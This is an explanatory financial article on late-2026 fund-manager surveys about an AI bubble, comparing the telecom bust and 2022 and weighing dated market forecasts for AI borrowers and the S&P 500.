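In Bank of America's November survey, published on the 17th, 34% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk" (an unlikely event that would do great damage), up from 23% in October, Kommersant reported. Another 31% chose a credit event at an AI hyperscaler, such as a default. The share that named a disorderly rise in bond yields fell to 13%, from between 31% and 33% in the previous two months.

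Each manager picks one risk from a list, so these percentages measure the share of managers who chose each risk, not the probability that it will happen. Suppose 34 of 100 managers think there is a 10% chance that an AI bubble will burst, and the other 66 think the chance is 2%. The average estimate is then 4.7%, even though 34% might name it as the biggest risk. If every manager put the chance at 3% and thought everything else less likely, the survey figure would be 100%.

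The drop to 13% hardly means that bond yields had become safe, since the ten-year Treasury yield was still close to 5% in November. Votes for one risk reduce the votes for the others, and more managers were now more worried about something else.

The 31% is easy to confuse with a figure from a separate question. HedgeCo Insights reported that 38% of managers thought AI hyperscaler bonds were the most likely source of a credit event, ahead of private credit at 30%. Managers were asked where a credit event would start if there were one, so a manager who thought one very unlikely could still choose hyperscaler bonds.

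Although 52% of managers forecast a cut in capital spending, that doesn't mean the chance of a cut was 52%. If every manager thought a cut was 60% likely, all of them might say they expected one. The question also asked about *at least one* company, so a manager could expect a cut while thinking it unlikely at any particular company. If each of five hyperscalers had a 13% chance of announcing a cut, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

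The managers' holdings give a more mixed picture than their fears. They had moved a good deal of money out of technology stocks, but more of them still held above their benchmark weight than below it. The gap between the two groups was 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October, the largest reduction since June 2006. Only 3% predicted a recession. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) notes that the answers record opinions and do not establish that a bubble exists.

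### The telecom bust and 2022

Two earlier falls in technology shares had very different effects on corporate debt. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that was slow to arrive. When investors stopped funding them, many could not pay their lenders. WorldCom, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the biggest American bankruptcy up to that time.

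Shares also fell sharply in 2022, when the Fed raised rates to fight inflation, but few companies defaulted. Many had borrowed at low fixed rates in 2020 and 2021 and did not need to refinance. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, but its lenders had little to worry about because it made large profits and sold its first bonds only in August.

| | 2000–02 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
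| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | about 25% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq composite | 78% | about a third |
| The Fed's policy rate | Cut from 6.5% to 1.25% | Raised from near zero to above 4% |
| High-yield companies that defaulted | About one in ten in 2001 | Fewer than 2% |
| Average investment-grade bond | Gained value | Lost about 15% |

In 2022 shares and the average corporate bond fell together because higher interest rates hurt both. In 2000–02 the bonds of telecom companies collapsed with their shares, but other investment-grade bonds gained as interest rates fell. A warning that AI shares and bonds might "fall together" could therefore refer to lower bond prices or to actual defaults. An investor who held sound bonds through 2022 could still expect full repayment, but many of the telecom company WorldCom's lenders never got all their money back.

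In 2026, as in 2022, interest rates are high and fast-growing companies have expensive shares. Companies are also borrowing heavily to build capacity before all the customers have arrived, as they did in the telecom boom, and the neoclouds most closely resemble the telecom companies of that time. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed report, investment in data centers might soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s, but the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for it, at least until 2026.

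The Fed would have less room to cut interest rates in a joint fall now than it had in 2000–02, which would add to the danger. After the dot-com crash, low inflation allowed it to cut rates by more than five percentage points. Its policy rate is now about 4% after the September increase, and above-target inflation would give it more reason to hesitate. The Bank of England says rising debts also leave governments less able to respond to a new shock.

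### The case against a joint collapse

The largest borrowers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, can pay their debts because they have profitable businesses that do not depend on AI investors. A telecom company that had spent its cash on cable had no similar income. If lenders became reluctant to lend, most hyperscalers could slow their building and still pay interest. But their position is weakening. In September, 证券时报 cited a projection that the top hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, would turn negative by 2027.

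Banks are also in good condition to absorb losses. According to Yicai, the Fed found that their regulatory capital was close to record levels and that their reliance on money that can leave quickly was well below its 2022 peak. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not owe to anyone, so losses reduce it before they reach depositors. The main reservation is that banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets. A further rise in long-term yields would increase those losses and hurt AI companies at the same time.

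Household debt was low relative to the economy by historical standards, and most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes. That makes a repeat of 2008 unlikely, because losses on AI would not come at a time when millions of borrowers were already close to default. Corporate debt was less reassuring because, although it had been shrinking relative to the economy, it remained in the top quarter of its historical range.

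The argument that investors have plenty of cash to buy cheap shares is weaker. Bank of America's fund managers held only 3.6% of their assets in cash, down from 3.9% in October, and margin account customers had little cash compared with their debts. HedgeCo Insights warns that low cash combined with sales of popular shares can make prices swing more. According to Yicai's summary, money market funds, which invest in safe short-term debt, kept growing, but their owners may prefer to keep that money safe in a crisis rather than buy shares.

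Demand for AI is harder to judge. The high rents for old chips and CoreWeave's signed contracts suggest that customers want the computing power. OpenAI may have been growing quickly even though it reportedly missed its revenue target by nearly 20%. But the ECB warned that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to measure. Revenue from people and businesses that use AI would also have to keep growing for years to cover the companies' spending commitments.

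The autumn's prices also support the sceptics. CoreWeave's bonds had collapsed by mid-October, five weeks before the S&P 500 entered a correction, and data-center bonds steadied in late October while chip shares plunged. If each market were strongly pushing the other down, their steepest falls should have come closer together. A larger shock could still create links that the 11.6% fall did not, because hedge funds sell unrelated assets mainly when their losses are severe.

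### Forecasts with dates

Capital Economics was optimistic about stocks only until the end of 2026. In September, its senior markets economist, James Reilly, repeated a prediction that the S&P 500 would end the year at 8,250 and then drop 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027, 证券时报 reported.

The 21% fall starts from a level the index had not reached. From its close of 7,297 on 4 December, a fall to 6,500 would be 10.9%. From the October record of about 7,817, it would be 16.8%, short of a bear market. Quoting "a crash of 21%" in December would therefore exaggerate how much further Capital Economics expected shares to fall.

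| Forecast or expectation | When to check it | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 at 8,250 (Capital Economics) | End of 2026 | 13% above the index |
| Two Fed rate increases, as reported in November (Yicai) | Early 2027 | No scheduled meeting since the forecast |
| At least one hyperscaler cuts spending (52% of Bank of America's managers) | Mid-May 2027 | Undecided |
| AI companies need more finance (Bank of England) | End of 2027 | Undecided |
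| S&P 500 at 6,500 (Capital Economics) | End of 2027 | 10.9% below the index |

Stock analysts were more hopeful than Capital Economics. 证券时报 reported in September that their forecasts for profit growth at S&P 500 companies over the next 12 months were about as high as at the peak of the dot-com boom. If companies meet those forecasts, shares will look cheaper without any fall in price. But analysts at the dot-com peak were badly wrong.

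Capital Economics' forecast of 6,500 covers only shares. Higher interest rates could bring the index down to that level, much as they brought shares down in 2022, even if every large AI borrower paid its debts on time.
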